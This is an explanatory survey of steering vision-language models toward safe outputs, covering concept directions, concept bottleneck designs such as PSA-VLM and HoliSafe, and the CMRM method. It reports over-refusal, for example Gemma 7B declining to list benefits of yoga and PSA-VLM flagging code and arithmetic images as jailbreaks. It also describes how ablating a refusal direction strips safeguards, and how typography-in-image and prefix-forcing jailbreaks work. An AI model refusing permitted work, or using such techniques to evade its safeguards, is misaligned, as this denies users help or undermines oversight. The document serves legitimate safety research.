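# Steering vision-language models toward safe outputs through concepts in their internal representations

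## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how its hidden states can be changed

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, documents and screens, and some robots use them to plan actions. Developers train VLMs to decline harmful requests, as they do with text-only chatbots, but this training fails often enough that researchers have looked for other means of control. One is *representation intervention*, which means changing a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Hidden states, also called activations, are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing an input, and some patterns in them appear to stand for human concepts such as "weapon" or "harmful". *Steering* is representation intervention done while the model answers, without changing its weights (the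 parameters it learned in training).

The methods differ in where they get their concepts. Some researchers build a layer of named concepts into the model, some add or remove a single direction in the hidden states, and some break the hidden state up with a dictionary of thousands of named entries. Each method works as described only if the numbers it changes correspond to the named concept. This needs to be checked separately from safety scores, because a model that refuses everything also does well on many safety tests. Part of the evidence comes from text-only language models and may not carry over to images.

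### From image to next token

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of a street crossing with the question "Can I cross now?" The answer depends on the colour of the traffic light, so the model has to combine the image and the question.

Most VLMs do this with an image encoder, a language model, and a small network between them called a projector. LLaVA-1.5, an open model on which researchers have tried many steering methods, is a simple example. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it from the image encoder CLIP, which was trained on captioned images; a two-layer projector; and the chat model Vicuna. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel picture into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and returns one vector for each of the 576 patches. According to *X-LLaVA*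 (2024), each vector has 1,024 numbers, and the projector converts it into a vector of 5,120, the size the language model uses. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single learned matrix, W. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes this conversion as H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the converted ones.

The projected vectors are called *visual tokens*. A token is ordinarily a word or a piece of one, which a language model first turns into a vector. Visual tokens have the same length as those word vectors and go into the same sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". For the street crossing, LLaVA-1.5's input sequence would contain 576 visual tokens, a handful of tokens for the question, and a few formatting tokens that mark where the answer should begin.

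This sequence then passes through the layers of the language model, 28 of them in InternVL3-8B and 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. At every position the model keeps one vector, the hidden state x, and each layer adds to it twice:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

At each position, the attention step brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the result. Only the last position can therefore draw on the whole image and the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It uses these to produce the next token, here perhaps "No", then appends that token and repeats the process. Much steering research therefore works at the last position. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues,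 for instance, define a model's safety verdict as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" at that position.

Newer models vary this design. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so larger images yield more tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. An edit to the projector's main output would not change these added vectors. Most Gemma 4 models have a separate encoder, but the 12B model does not, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) studies that model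 and Inkling-Small, which also has no separate encoder.

### Why an image can undo safety training

The LLaVA recipe connects an already trained language model to an already trained image encoder. Any safety training the language model has had used only text. One might expect it to still refuse the requests it refuses in text when they come with an image.

A language model's safety training often fails to carry over to requests that include an image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired 1,110 malicious requests with harmless images, using requests that made sense without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the pairs, but to only 1.91% of the same requests as text alone. With a blank image the rate was still 56.87%, so the content of the picture can hardly be the cause. Replacing the picture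 with a written caption lowered the rate to 5.52%. The gap was much smaller on a second dataset of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. There the rate was 21.52% with the image and 12.73% without. The researchers propose that the language model learned to refuse from the hidden states that text produces, and that visual tokens push the last position's hidden state away from the region those states occupy. They also measured this shift.

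In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report somewhat different results for the same family of models. LLaVA-1.5 mostly refused harmful requests when the picture was unrelated to them, with attacks succeeding about 5.1% of the time on illegal activity and 2.3% on hate speech. Attacks succeeded more often when the picture was related to the request. In the strongest version, the harmful phrase appeared only in the image, so the question asked for steps to make "this product" and the image spelled out "bomb". This raised the attack success rate on illegal activity from 5.25% to 79.38% for the 7B model. They hypothesize that a relevant picture engages the part of the model that learned from image-text data without safety examples.

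The two studies' results conflict on whether an irrelevant picture does harm by itself. The studies used different requests and judges, and neither settles the question. The spelled-out word may also involve a separate problem, because a refusal tied to harmful words in the prompt isn't triggered when the prompt contains none.

Both accounts fit models assembled from already trained parts. In Qwen3-VL, only the projector is trained at first, then all components are trained together on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed data. Its successor, Qwen3.5, was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). It is less clear how far an explanation drawn from LLaVA applies to such models.

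### Concept directions

A hidden state with 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A *concept direction* is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a human concept. The simplest way to find one is to average the hidden states of inputs that contain the concept, average those of inputs that do not, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

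To see why this could work, suppose every hidden state is a sum, h = b + c·v + e, where b is common to all inputs, c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and e is everything else specific to the input. The average hidden state is b + v plus the mean of e for inputs with the concept, and b plus the mean of e for inputs without it. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels b, and if e has the same mean in both groups, it cancels too, leaving v.

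That last condition fails whenever the groups also differ in another way. If all the weapon photographs are dark and all the others are bright, the result reflects darkness as well as weapons, and the arithmetic cannot separate the two.

For example, suppose hidden states have two dimensions. The inputs with the concept have hidden states (4, 4) and (4, 6), with mean (4, 5), and those without it have (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by this length gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

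The derivation also assumed that a concept contributes the same vector v every time it occurs. This is a form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are represented as directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week represented as points on a circle, while the weak version is very hard to refute. A large share of the papers that mention the hypothesis, including those on steering, assume it to justify their tools and do not test it.

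Lee and colleagues argue that the claim becomes definite only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. One of their examples is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its hidden states distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy at the best layer. The survey also distinguishes being able to measure a concept along a direction from being able to change it by moving along that direction. The theory connecting the two covers only a model's last layer, but in experiments on sentiment, steering worked best in the middle layers.

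### Adding and removing a direction

If a hidden state is h = (3, 1) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along d is their dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is the amount of the concept in h, provided that d represents the concept it is labeled with.

*Removing* the direction, also known as projecting it out or directional ablation, subtracts exactly that component:

h − 2.6d = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

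The new component along d is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. *Adding* the direction, or activation addition, moves the state by a chosen amount. With a strength of 2:

h + 2d = (3, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6)

and the component rises from 2.6 to 4.6.

Addition shifts every hidden state by the same amount, whether or not it needs shifting, while removal sets each state's component along d to zero, so states with larger components move further. A component of zero does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. In the worked example, the average input without the concept was (1, 1), whose component along d is 1.4, so removal takes a state below the usual level for inputs without the concept.

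Subtracting a fixed multiple of a direction is addition with the sign reversed. At strength 2, it would leave h with a component of 0.6 and take a state that started at 1 to −1. These names are used loosely, so the formula is worth checking. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), which steers Qwen3-VL, describes a fixed subtraction as projecting away from a direction. Addition and removal both extend to several concepts at once. In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) write addition as a weighted sum of wanted directions minus a weighted sum of unwanted ones, and removal as projecting out the span of the unwanted directions.

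This approach became prominent in safety research through a result on text-only models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean hidden state over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to find the vector that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

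Removing this *refusal direction* at all layers and positions led the models to answer harmful requests they had previously declined. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this edit raised the attack success rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

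Later work on language models found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal (summarised in *Minionese*, 2026). VLM researchers have also adopted the difference-of-means method. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) computes the difference between the mean hidden states of refused and accepted inputs at the final input token, and tests whether a direction computed from text also makes multimodal models safer.

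### What makes an intervention faithful

An intervention is *faithful* if it changes the intended concept wherever that concept occurs and leaves other concepts alone. Four tests bear on this.

*The label should match the effect.* Researchers usually label a direction after the examples used to compute it, but the direction may have a different effect. Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, but named it "refusal" after its effect. Directions with different labels can also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), again on text, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, but steering along them produced a shared trade-off between refusing and over-refusing (declining harmless requests).

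*The direction should cause the behaviour.* A direction can track a verdict without producing it. Researchers can test for causation by checking whether removing the direction stops the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour. Any large enough change to the hidden states will disturb a model, so they also need to compare the results with those from random directions. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues include a further control, the direction along which the output layer distinguishes "Yes" from "No". Without it, a supposed safety direction might only reflect a preference for one word.

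*The effect should hold on unfamiliar attacks.* Researchers estimate a direction from the harmful inputs they have, but attackers can use others, such as role play, words drawn in an image, or pixel changes too small to notice. Success on the kind of attack that supplied the examples is weak evidence that the intervention will work on other kinds. Tests are more informative when they use attacks that weren't used to find the direction or set its strength, especially if the attacker knows about the intervention.

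*Steering should leave other behaviour unchanged*, including responses to harmless requests, fluency and general ability. When Luo and colleagues applied activation addition to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its safety score on MM-SafetyBench rose by an amount that depended heavily on the automatic judge, from 0.442 to 0.653 with one and from 0.652 to 0.735 with another. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell substantially, from 0.546 to 0.441.

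A direction that made a model refuse every input would do very well on the second and third of these tests but fail the other two, so a low attack success rate does not show that a direction passes all four.

### How benchmarks measure safety and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful inputs for which a model gives a harmful answer or does not refuse. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in VLM research.

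MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 question-image pairs, made from 1,680 questions across 13 risky scenarios with three images each, and measures how often the model engages with the malicious request. JailBreakV-28K (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *JailBreakV*) measures the attack success rate over 28,000 cases, of which 20,000 transfer text jailbreaks from language models and 8,000 put the attack in the image. MSSBench (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Multimodal Situational Safety*) has 1,960 pairs of a request and an image, half of them safe and half unsafe because of what the image shows, and scores accuracy on each half. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal as the share of 300 harmless requests that a model declines when the accompanying images look alarming or invite misreading.

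A model can look safe on MM-SafetyBench because it failed to recognize what the image showed and gave an irrelevant answer, so the benchmark also reports a *refusal rate*, the share of malicious requests that the model declines. On MSSBench's chat cases in 2024, GPT-4o answered nearly everything, so it handled 98.8% of the safe cases correctly but only 19.8% of the unsafe ones. Its average of 59.3% hides that gap. Models have improved a good deal since then. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.3% on the safe cases and 82.5% on the unsafe ones.

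The same audit found a flaw in the chat part of MSSBench. Its unsafe images tend to be larger files, and labeling an image unsafe whenever its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is correct in 82.3% of cases, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models tested. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected split on which this rule does no better than chance. The flaw also matters for steering, because in a model like Qwen3-VL, where image size determines the number of visual tokens, a difference of means over the original pairs could capture image size as well as danger.

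A model can label a scene unsafe and still answer a question about it without mentioning the danger. In one pair of scenes, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. When prompted to label the scenes, the small model LFM2.5-VL-3B gave the first a 1.8% probability of being unsafe and the second 70.4%. When given the user's question in the second scene without a safety instruction, it recommended a fast shutter speed and did not mention the track.

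## Safety concepts built into the model as an intermediate layer

In an ordinary VLM such as LFM2.5-VL-3B, nothing makes the answer depend on the model's own safety rating of a scene. Some researchers have tried to build in this dependence by adding a layer of named concepts, such as "pornography" or "privacy risk", between the input and the answer, and training the model to identify these concepts correctly. If the model computes its answer from that layer alone, a person can see which concepts led it to refuse and can change the answer by correcting a mistaken concept.

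### The concept bottleneck model

The design is older than today's VLMs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a model into two parts. The first part, g, takes an input x and returns a value for each of k concepts that people have named in advance. The second part, f, takes those values and returns the prediction:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Because f never receives the input x, the model's output can depend on x only through k numbers, one per concept. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label.

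They built such models for two tasks. One grades the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

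To correct a concept by hand, a user replaces one entry of ĉ and runs f again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set "bone spur" to zero and read the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Corrections do not always help, and the training method matters. If f learns from the true concept labels, it knows what to do with a corrected value. If f and g train together, they minimize a weighted sum:

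total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

With a small λ, the model can learn inaccurate concept values if they improve its final prediction. At λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly *increased* the error.

Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary network by training linear classifiers on its hidden states. These classifiers were less accurate than the bottleneck, with an average error of 0.68 on the x-ray concepts against 0.53. Koh and colleagues add that even with an accurate classifier, it is unclear how to change one concept in the hidden state without changing others. Steering methods face this problem, which a true bottleneck avoids by giving each concept its own unit.

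The main drawback is that the training examples need a label for every concept. Many researchers now let a VLM supply the labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) points out that such labels are unreliable and make the learned concepts less accurate. In the paper's experiments, expert labels on as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than VLM labels alone.

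### How PSA-VLM adds safety concepts to LLaVA

*PSA-VLM* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2024) applied the concept bottleneck to VLM safety. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, May 2024) had already described the same modules without calling them a concept bottleneck. Both papers start from LLaVA-1.5, keep its image encoder and projector, and add three parts.

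*The safety projector* sits beside the original projector and receives the same encoder output, h₀. The model therefore has two sets of image features, the ordinary hᵢ and the safety hₛ.

*The safety tokens* are vectors of 4,096 numbers that correspond to no word or image patch. Their values come entirely from training. There are two sets of 64, and the model joins one set to the ordinary features and the other to the safety features:

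[s₁; hᵢ] and [s₂; hₛ]

*The safety head* combines the user's text with the safety features through cross-attention. Each text position computes a set of weights over the vectors in [s₂; hₛ] and takes their weighted average, so the result depends on both the question and the image. Two classifiers then read the first of the resulting vectors, h_attn:

risk type = softmax(W_t · h_attn)

risk level = softmax(W_l · h_attn)

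The six risk types are politics, illegal content (including pornography and jailbreaks), insults and bullying, fairness, privacy, and misleading content. The three levels are low, medium and high, and the head can also classify an input as clean.

Training has two stages. In stage I, the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the safety modules learn from about 11,000 risky image-text pairs and 3,000 clean ones. The loss is a sum:

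L(stage I) = L_type + L_level + L_LLM

The first two terms are cross-entropies, which are large when a classifier gives the correct type or level a low probability. L_LLM is the usual language-model loss, the cross-entropy over the tokens of the reference answer. This stage took about an hour on four GPUs.

In stage II the language model trains too, on about 100,000 examples, with L_LLM as the only loss. To save computation, Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They write in the main text that the safety modules also train in this stage, but their table of settings lists only the language model, and in the May version the modules stay frozen.

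The predicted risk type and level affect the model's answer through a written warning that the system adds to the user's prompt. The paper expresses this as a product of conditional probabilities, but the implementation is a lookup table containing a warning the researchers wrote for each combination of type and level. For a low privacy risk, the warning mentions a possible risk to personal privacy and asks for caution. At the medium level, it describes the risk as present and usually permits a refusal. At the high level, it instructs the model to refuse and supplies the opening words of an apology. If the image is clean, the system adds no warning.

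### What the safety modules changed

The main test was RTVLM, a benchmark of ten tasks on which GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 10. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 6.39. With the safety modules added, it averaged 8.18 when the language model was frozen and 8.26 when it was tuned. On a separate set of pornographic images, the score rose from 1.19 to 7.49 with the language model frozen and to 6.82 with it tuned.

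Ordinary safety fine-tuning did nearly as well as PSA-VLM. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 8.09 on RTVLM after LoRA training on VLGuard, a dataset of unsafe images with suitable answers. It also scored 6.83 on pornography, about the same as the tuned PSA-VLM, and slightly higher than that model on cyberbullying. PSA-VLM's small advantage on RTVLM is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues trained it on 80% of RTVLM and kept the rest for testing. Their training set also included images from VLGuard.

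The scoring may have favoured PSA-VLM in another way. For pornographic images, the instructions to GPT-4 reserve scores of 9 and 10 for refusals that give reasons and offer the user positive guidance. Several of PSA-VLM's added warnings tell the model to guide the user, so part of the gain could come from this match in wording.

An ablation, in which the researchers left out the head, the tokens or both, gives a better idea of what each part does:

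| Safety head | Safety tokens | RTVLM | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| No | Yes | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| Yes | No | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The version without the tokens or the head already scores 1.2 points more than the original LLaVA on RTVLM. That is almost two thirds of the total gain of 1.87, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the training. The tokens alone add almost nothing. The head adds half a point on RTVLM and more than six points on pornography.

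The pornography result may simply occur because the head recognizes the picture, the system adds an instruction to refuse, and the language model follows it. But training the head also shapes the safety features that the language model receives, and the ablation does not separate the two effects. Adding the same warnings to the prompts of an unmodified LLaVA, with an ordinary image classifier choosing them, would help separate the effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

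### Harmless images that the safety head flagged

*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* reports that the safety head identified the risk level correctly 96% of the time and the risk type 94%, averaged over four held-out test sets. The test images came from the same kinds of sources as the training images.

PSA-VLM-7B did much worse on MME, a general benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Its total for perception was 1,268.7, against 1,487.9 for the original LLaVA. It scored 23.2 out of 200 on recognizing celebrities and zero on translation. The head labeled pictures of computer code, arithmetic and Chinese phrases as jailbreaks, a type of illegal content. It also labeled film posters as deceptive advertising and nude artworks as pornography.

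Liu and colleagues acknowledge these false positives. They loosened the conditions for filtering an image, which raised the perception total to 1,479.5. Their claim that safety reduces general performance only slightly relies on this figure, but they do not report how the change affected the safety scores. They also report higher general scores after dropping the images that PSA-VLM judged unsafe, but this excludes many of its mistakes.

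The May version includes a direct measurement of over-refusal that the November version omits. On XSTest, a text-only set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, the original LLaVA answered 91.20% of the safe prompts, and LLaVA with safety modules answered 76.89%. The share of unsafe prompts answered fell from 26.50% to 7.46%. The modules helped much less against a simple jailbreak in which the user tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here is". This attack succeeded 78.27% of the time without the modules and 67.56% with them.

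### Whether PSA-VLM is a bottleneck

In Koh and colleagues' model, f receives only the concept values, while PSA-VLM's language model receives the ordinary image features hᵢ, the safety tokens, the safety features and any warning text. A picture of a gun therefore still reaches the language model through hᵢ, whatever the safety head predicts. This conflicts with the PSA-VLM paper's description of the modules as "ensuring that only aligned, concept-driven representations" influence the model's decisions.

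A person also can't tell whether a safety token is wrong or what to change it to, since Liu and colleagues describe the tokens as "an implicit concept whose semantics are incomprehensible". The predicted type and level are the only values in the system that a person can both read and correct, and they affect the output only through the warning.

Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct path from the input to the prediction, which they called a side channel, because it can supply information that the concepts leave out. They warned that the side channel may also carry the concept a person is trying to correct, so the correction may not fully change that concept's effect on the prediction.

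A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose a model refuses whenever its risk score exceeds 0.5, and computes the score as

0.6 × weapon + 0.6 × r

where r is a number that the network computes directly from the image. For a picture of a gun, both values are 1 and the score is 1.2. A person who sets "weapon" to 0 gets a score of 0.6, and the model still refuses. In a strict bottleneck there would be no r, the score would fall to 0, and the model would answer.

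Setting a concept to a false value and checking whether the answer changes to match shows how much the concept controls the model. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment in their main text. Their supplement makes a similar comparison, with the control on and off, but gives only one example for each risk type. In one example, the picture shows a woman holding a sign that reads "I am not a virus". With the control on, the model declined to describe the picture because of possible bias. With it off, the model described her and suggested that she might be infected.

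The supplement also describes switching off the defence against pornography while leaving the others on. The researchers chose all of these examples by hand and give no success rates. They control the output by rewriting the prompt, so the examples mostly show that the language model follows written instructions.

A fuller test would assign false types and levels to many images and count how many answers changed. If PSA-VLM still refused pornographic images labeled as clean, the ordinary features or the safety tokens must carry the information that the images are unsafe. For the reverse case, such as a holiday photograph labeled as a high privacy risk, the test would need to compare PSA-VLM with plain LLaVA given the same warning. If both models refused equally often, the built-in concept layer would have added nothing to the effect of the prompt.

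### Concept leakage

Even with the side channel closed, the concepts might not mean what their names suggest. *Concept leakage* occurs when the values in a concept layer carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how this happens when a model passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. A person would take both 0.81 and 0.84 for "weapon" to mean that there is probably a weapon, but the second part of the model could learn to use the difference as a signal for something else, such as whether the photograph was taken indoors.

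A large concept layer can leak everything. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that a model can stay accurate even when its concept layer is random. Suppose an ordinary classifier multiplies an image's features φ by a matrix W. Now insert a concept layer, a matrix C with random entries and at least as many concepts as there are features. Such a matrix almost always has a left inverse C⁺, meaning that C⁺C is the identity. If the final layer learns F = W·C⁺, then

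F·C·φ = W·C⁺·C·φ = W·φ

The predictions are identical to the original classifier's, even though the "concepts" are random mixtures of features. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts as labeled.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study models with named concepts ĉ and a second, unnamed path z. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average error:

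η(S) = error after correcting S − error before

Earlier work proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. First, z contains all the task information that the concepts lack. Second, information about each named concept stays in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that η can be arbitrarily large even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

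Correcting a concept can make the output worse even when the correction is accurate. For example, a model might compute a risk score by adding the value of its "weapon" concept to z, the value from an unnamed path. The model regularly fails to recognize sheathed knives, and training has adjusted z to compensate. For a sheathed knife whose correct risk score is 1, the model computes 0 + 1 = 1. If a person then corrects the "weapon" concept to 1, z does not change, so the score becomes 2.

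Verghese and colleagues found more of this harm in experiments where the named concepts covered less of what the task required. Training a model to perform well when all its concepts are correct did not reliably protect users who corrected only a few, which is more likely in practice. The harm fell substantially when they added a penalty for corrections that increase the error.

Such harm is possible in PSA-VLM because its six types and three levels cannot describe everything that makes an answer unsafe, and its ordinary image features can carry information outside these named concepts. Nobody appears to have measured whether corrections to the model do cause harm.

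### HoliSafe and later designs

The best-documented successor is the visual guard module in *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the Findings track of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The module is a small two-layer network that can be added to different VLMs. It pools the hidden states of the visual tokens after the language model's last layer, for example by averaging them, and classifies the image as "safe" or as one of 18 kinds of harm. For a picture of a theft, the model can decline the request and also output the label "property crimes" with a probability of 91.9%.

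Lee and colleagues trained the module and the VLM together on 10,215 examples, plus about 10,000 ordinary ones to limit over-refusal. The examples cover five combinations of safe and unsafe images and requests, including pairs that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Their benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, covers the same combinations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the attack success rates were as follows, in percent, with SafeLLaVA-7B as the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that has the module:

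| Image and request | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard-7B | SafeLLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 78.6 | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| Safe image, unsafe request | 75.9 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| Unsafe image, safe request | 70.9 | 63.7 | 22.3 |
| Both safe, dangerous together | 91.2 | 47.9 | 12.1 |

SafeLLaVA-7B refused only 1.3% of the harmless requests, and its average on four general benchmarks was almost the same as LLaVA's. The effect on general ability varied more in other models, and the version built on Gemma 3 27B lost 4.9 points on MMMU.

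Despite these results, the guard module is further from a bottleneck than PSA-VLM's safety head. The model outputs the module's label alongside the answer and does not use the label to write the answer. Koh and colleagues noted that changing a predicted concept in a model with this structure does not affect the final prediction, so changing "property crimes" to "safe" would leave the refusal the same. Lee and colleagues present the label as a justification for the refusal, but a correct label could still have played no part in producing the refusal. They leave steering the answer with the module to future work.

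The last row of the table supports this reading. The images there are safe, so the correct label is "safe" and cannot explain why SafeLLaVA-7B usually refuses, as it should. Joint training with the module may still have improved the hidden states. However, the reported ablations vary the module's size and the amount of ordinary training data without removing the module, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the module and how much from the new examples.

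HoliSafe also has a shortcut, since some models can usually tell which pairs are dangerous from the request alone. Barrios and Barrios gave 14 models the request without the image and tested how well they ranked dangerous pairs above harmless ones. They used only pairs whose image and request were each safe separately. The best model ranked the dangerous pair higher 91.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models ranked pairs better from the request alone than from the full scene. A VLM trained on HoliSafe could thus learn to recognize how its dangerous requests are worded.

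That probably doesn't fully explain SafeLLaVA's improvement. On SIUO, a separate benchmark of images and requests that are safe individually but dangerous together, SafeLLaVA answered safely 60.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 43.1% for VLGuard-7B.

Researchers have since used HoliSafe to train other kinds of safety system. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses it to train a detector for mixture-of-experts VLMs, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. The detector uses the scores the model uses to choose among these subnetworks. Its evaluation includes MM-SafetyBench, which was not used in training and so is a useful check for the wording shortcut. *SafeRI* (2026), which intervenes on individual tokens, also tests for over-refusal with XSTest and MSSBench.

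No strict bottleneck has turned up among these later safety designs, although one may exist. Some researchers have instead put the named concepts in a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds hidden states from a learned dictionary) or in reasoning that the model writes before its answer. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) describes a method for text-only models that is closer to steering. The method gives readable values for harmful concepts and suppresses the corresponding directions.

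Shi and colleagues built a strict bottleneck for a simpler task, using CLIP, which matches images with text but does not write answers. One layer converts the image into concept values, and another does the same for the text. The model sets negative values to zero, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the largest products to get a matching score. The score uses no other image features, so a user can see how much each concept contributed.

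This strictness made the model less accurate than CLIP at classification, on average by 3.94 percentage points after training on the target dataset and by 9.84 points without that training. A VLM that writes free-form answers would probably lose more accuracy, because its concept layer would need an entry for every detail a user might ask about.

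## Removing the shift that an image causes in the hidden states

Steering avoids the loss of accuracy that a strict concept layer causes. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* introduced an early steering method for VLM safety, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). Liu and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers to requests with pictures to a shift that the image causes in the hidden state. CMRM is meant to undo that shift, and it doesn't start from a named concept.

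### How CMRM measures and reverses the shift

To see the shift, the researchers gave the models requests with the original picture, a blank one or one obscured by random noise, and the same requests as text only, with or without a caption. They recorded the hidden state at the last position after the top layer and plotted these states in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, the inputs with pictures were clearly separated from those without, and blank and noisy pictures fell on the same side as real ones.

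This shows that a picture moves the hidden state, but not that the move causes unsafe answers. To test that, CMRM reverses the move. It treats the observed state as an ideal state h\*, which contains the picture's content, plus an unwanted shift:

h(request, image) = h\* + α[h(request, blank) − h(request)]

The strength α says how much of the shift is present. Solving for h\* gives the correction:

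h\* = h(request, image) + α[h(request) − h(request, blank)]

Suppose the state is (6, 2) with the real picture, (5, 1) with a blank one and (2, 5) with no picture. The correction vector is (2, 5) − (5, 1) = (−3, 4). At α = 1, the corrected state is (6, 2) + (−3, 4) = (3, 6). This equals the text-only state plus (1, 1), the difference between the real-picture and blank-picture states. At α = 2, the corrected state would be (0, 10), well past the text-only state.

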